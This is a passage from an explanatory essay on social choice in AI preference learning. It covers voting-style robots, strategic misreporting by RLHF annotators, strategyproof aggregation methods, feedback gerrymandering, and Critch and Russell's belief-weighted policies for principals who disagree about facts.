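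Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot carry out each person's choice only the first time she makes it. Once Alice has had toast, she gains nothing by choosing it again, so she moves on to pasta and gradually reveals her whole ranking. An option earns 1 point from each person who picks it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The robot may stop after any round and pick an option at random, which gives people a reason to start with their favourites. If it gets through all the rounds, which happens half the time, it picks each option with probability proportional to that option's points.

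The best possible sum is then at most a constant times √(M log M) times the sum the robot achieves on average, where M is now the number of options. This is a weak guarantee, since with 100 options the factor is about 21 before the constant. In the example, toast and cake each end with 1⅓ points and pasta with 1, so the robot makes pasta about 30 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it had ignored both people. It can't do much better from rankings alone. If pasta had been worth only 0.1 to each of them and their favourites 0.9, Alice and Bob would have ranked the dishes the same way, but pasta would have been the worst choice.

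### When demonstrations are expensive enough

Some demonstrations do carry high stakes. Commuters whose cars record their routes still have to get to work, and few would take a long detour every morning to influence a traffic system. But the stakes must be high compared with everything the robot will do later, because the more useful it is after training, the more people can gain by misleading it. In the voting version, ten turns each were enough for a robot that then acted once. If it went on to cook 100 dinners, each person would need more than 1,000 turns.

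The stakes also have to come from the preferences the robot is trying to learn. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was making racist comments within 24 hours because pranksters had trained it to. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. They may be right, but people are careful at work because of their employer, so Tay would have learned what employers tolerate.

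Another drawback of high stakes is that they discourage teaching as well as lying. In the paperclip game, a person with θ = 0.49 made one of each item to guide the assistant. If her own two items had mattered a thousand times as much as the assistant's, she would have made two staples.

### Feedback that costs nothing to fake

Language models learn mostly from people with very little at stake. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the people who rank a model's outputs in RLHF as hired annotators. An annotator doesn't bear the consequences of the answers she prefers, so in Fickinger's terms β is close to zero.

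*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) finds that standard reward learning behaves like the Borda count, the voting rule under which one voter could change the winner from cake to toast. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single labeler can gain by misreporting her preferences. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain this way. Suppose one labeler cares only about wit and another only about accuracy, and the answer with the higher total reward wins. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, and answer B scores 3/4 on wit and 0 on accuracy. If both labelers are honest, A wins by 1 to 3/4. If the first labeler pretends to dislike accuracy as much as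 she likes wit, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins, which raises her own reward from 1/2 to 3/4. In the worst case, one such labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for everyone else.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to prove that with k labelers, a method that prevents this completely (a strategyproof method) can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value. For example, each of ten labelers may have a different favourite answer worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is then worth 9.9 in total, and any favourite only 1. But if a method reliably picked the second choice, each labeler would have a reason to pretend that she hated it.

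Their remedy is to estimate each labeler's weight on every feature and use the median, with a cautious allowance for estimation errors. A labeler whose weight is already above the median can't move it by claiming a larger one. The remaining gain from lying shrinks as each person provides more labels, though halving it takes four times as many labels. The method requires a model that can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which isn't possible if, say, wit comes at the expense of accuracy. The median also has to be close to the average. If three labelers mildly like a feature (0.1 each) and two strongly dislike it (−1 each), the sum is −1.7 but the median is 0.1, so the method favors a feature that the majority barely wants.

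*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats each query as a separate vote between two answers, so that no one gains by misreporting their preferences (strategyproofness). Gibbard's theorem allows this when there are only two outcomes, and a vote on one query doesn't affect the others. One special case draws a person at random for each query and gives the answer that person would give. A single model can reproduce this on average because its answers are also random.

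They also prove that ordinary RLHF already comes close to this. If the training queries resemble those the model will face, and everyone's preferences depend linearly on the same features, the trained model affects people as if it had picked a random labeler for each query and copied her choice. This is strategyproof when labelers make no errors. This result doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who studied systems that estimate how strongly each person feels and then pick the answer with the best combined score. Strength of feeling has no influence in the random-labeler system, so labelers gain nothing by exaggerating.

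For the same reason, that system can greatly harm a few people with a lot at stake when most people mildly prefer the opposite, and there is no limit to how far it can fall short of the best possible sum. Wojtowicz and colleagues found nothing so extreme in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers would have been worse off than with a model that chose at random. This was true under RLHF, under the random-labeler system with equal chances for everyone, and even under the model with the highest sum.

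A designer can rule this out by setting a floor and maximising the sum only over models that leave nobody below it. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than with random answers. The highest floor that a model can meet is the egalitarian minimum. Floors lowered the average, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people. Floors also rely on honest reports, because anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor gets extra weight.

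Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no settled opinion to report. This may be a bigger problem with real labels than deliberate lying. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Even when everyone rates honestly, the person who assigns the work can skew what the AI learns. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who uses people's past ratings to decide who judges what. If Alice tends to call health advice unsafe and Bob tends to call political answers unsafe, giving her the health questions and him the political ones produces more "unsafe" labels, although both are honest and do as much work as before. Such assignments raised the share of new answers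 that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 16 to 72 per cent in one split of a chatbot-safety dataset, but only from 0 to 5 per cent in another. On ratings of road hazards, the organiser could push the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Assigning some of the work by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the effect.

### When people also disagree about the facts

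Alice and Bob may also expect different things to happen. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for the other. By a theorem of Harsanyi's, if they share the same beliefs, every such policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that this fails when their beliefs differ. If each of them judges policies by her or his own beliefs, the robot must at every step maximise

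w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂]

Here P₁(o) is the probability, under Alice's initial beliefs, of everything the robot has observed so far, given its actions, and E₁[U₁] is her expected utility under those beliefs. The second term is the same for Bob. The starting weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed, but the robot gives more and more priority to whichever person predicted events better.

In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot will divide a cake of unknown colour between Alice and Bob. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake is worth 20. The robot starts with equal weights on their preferences. If the cake is red, Alice's share of the weight rises to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so she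 gets it all. If the cake is green, Bob gets it all. Before the colour is known, each is 90 per cent sure of getting the whole cake, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy. Both prefer it to an even split, which gives them 20. Critch and Russell show that any robot with fixed weights leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

The policy amounts to a bet on whose beliefs are more accurate, and even a mild disagreement can eventually have a large effect on whom it favours. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weight, but Alice thinks it rains on 60 per cent of days and Bob thinks 40. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. After ten days, seven of them rainy, she has 84 per cent of the weight. If it does rain on 60 per cent of days, Bob's share eventually shrinks to almost nothing.

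Whether this is fair depends partly on what the two people have agreed to. The theorem assumes that each knows what the other believes and still disagrees, and that both know the policy they are choosing. Adults may make bets under those conditions. Critch and Russell's larger aim is to make shared AI systems attractive enough that rival nations would rather build one together than race each other. A policy is easier to agree on when both sides expect to gain from it, but the side that loses the bet may stop honouring the agreement.

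But they agree only because at least one of them is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this spurious unanimity, and gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. If the real chance of red is p, the policy is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. These add up to 30, so they can't both be more than 20, whereas an even split is worth 20 to each of them, or 40 in total. A robot that judged policies by how things turn out for Alice and Bob would split the cake.

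In a longer game, Bob's bad forecast would also make his needs count for less in every later decision, even those unrelated to the weather, and a bad forecast is a poor reason to ignore what somebody needs. A minimum weight for each person would protect him, but the robot would then no longer be Pareto-optimal by the principals' own beliefs. Critch and Russell suggest helping principals share information first, perhaps in exchange for a change in the weights, so that fewer of their disagreements turn into bets.

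The theorem takes everyone's beliefs as given. If the robot had to ask for them, that could give people a reason to lie about their beliefs too. Suppose Alice is really 60 per cent sure that the cake is red. If she admits this, a green cake leaves Bob with 69 per cent of the weight, just enough for him to get all of it, so she expects 0.6 × 30 = 18. If she claims to be only 50 per cent sure, a green cake leaves Bob with 64 per cent, and the robot splits it. She still gets the whole cake if it is red, so by her real beliefs she expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26.
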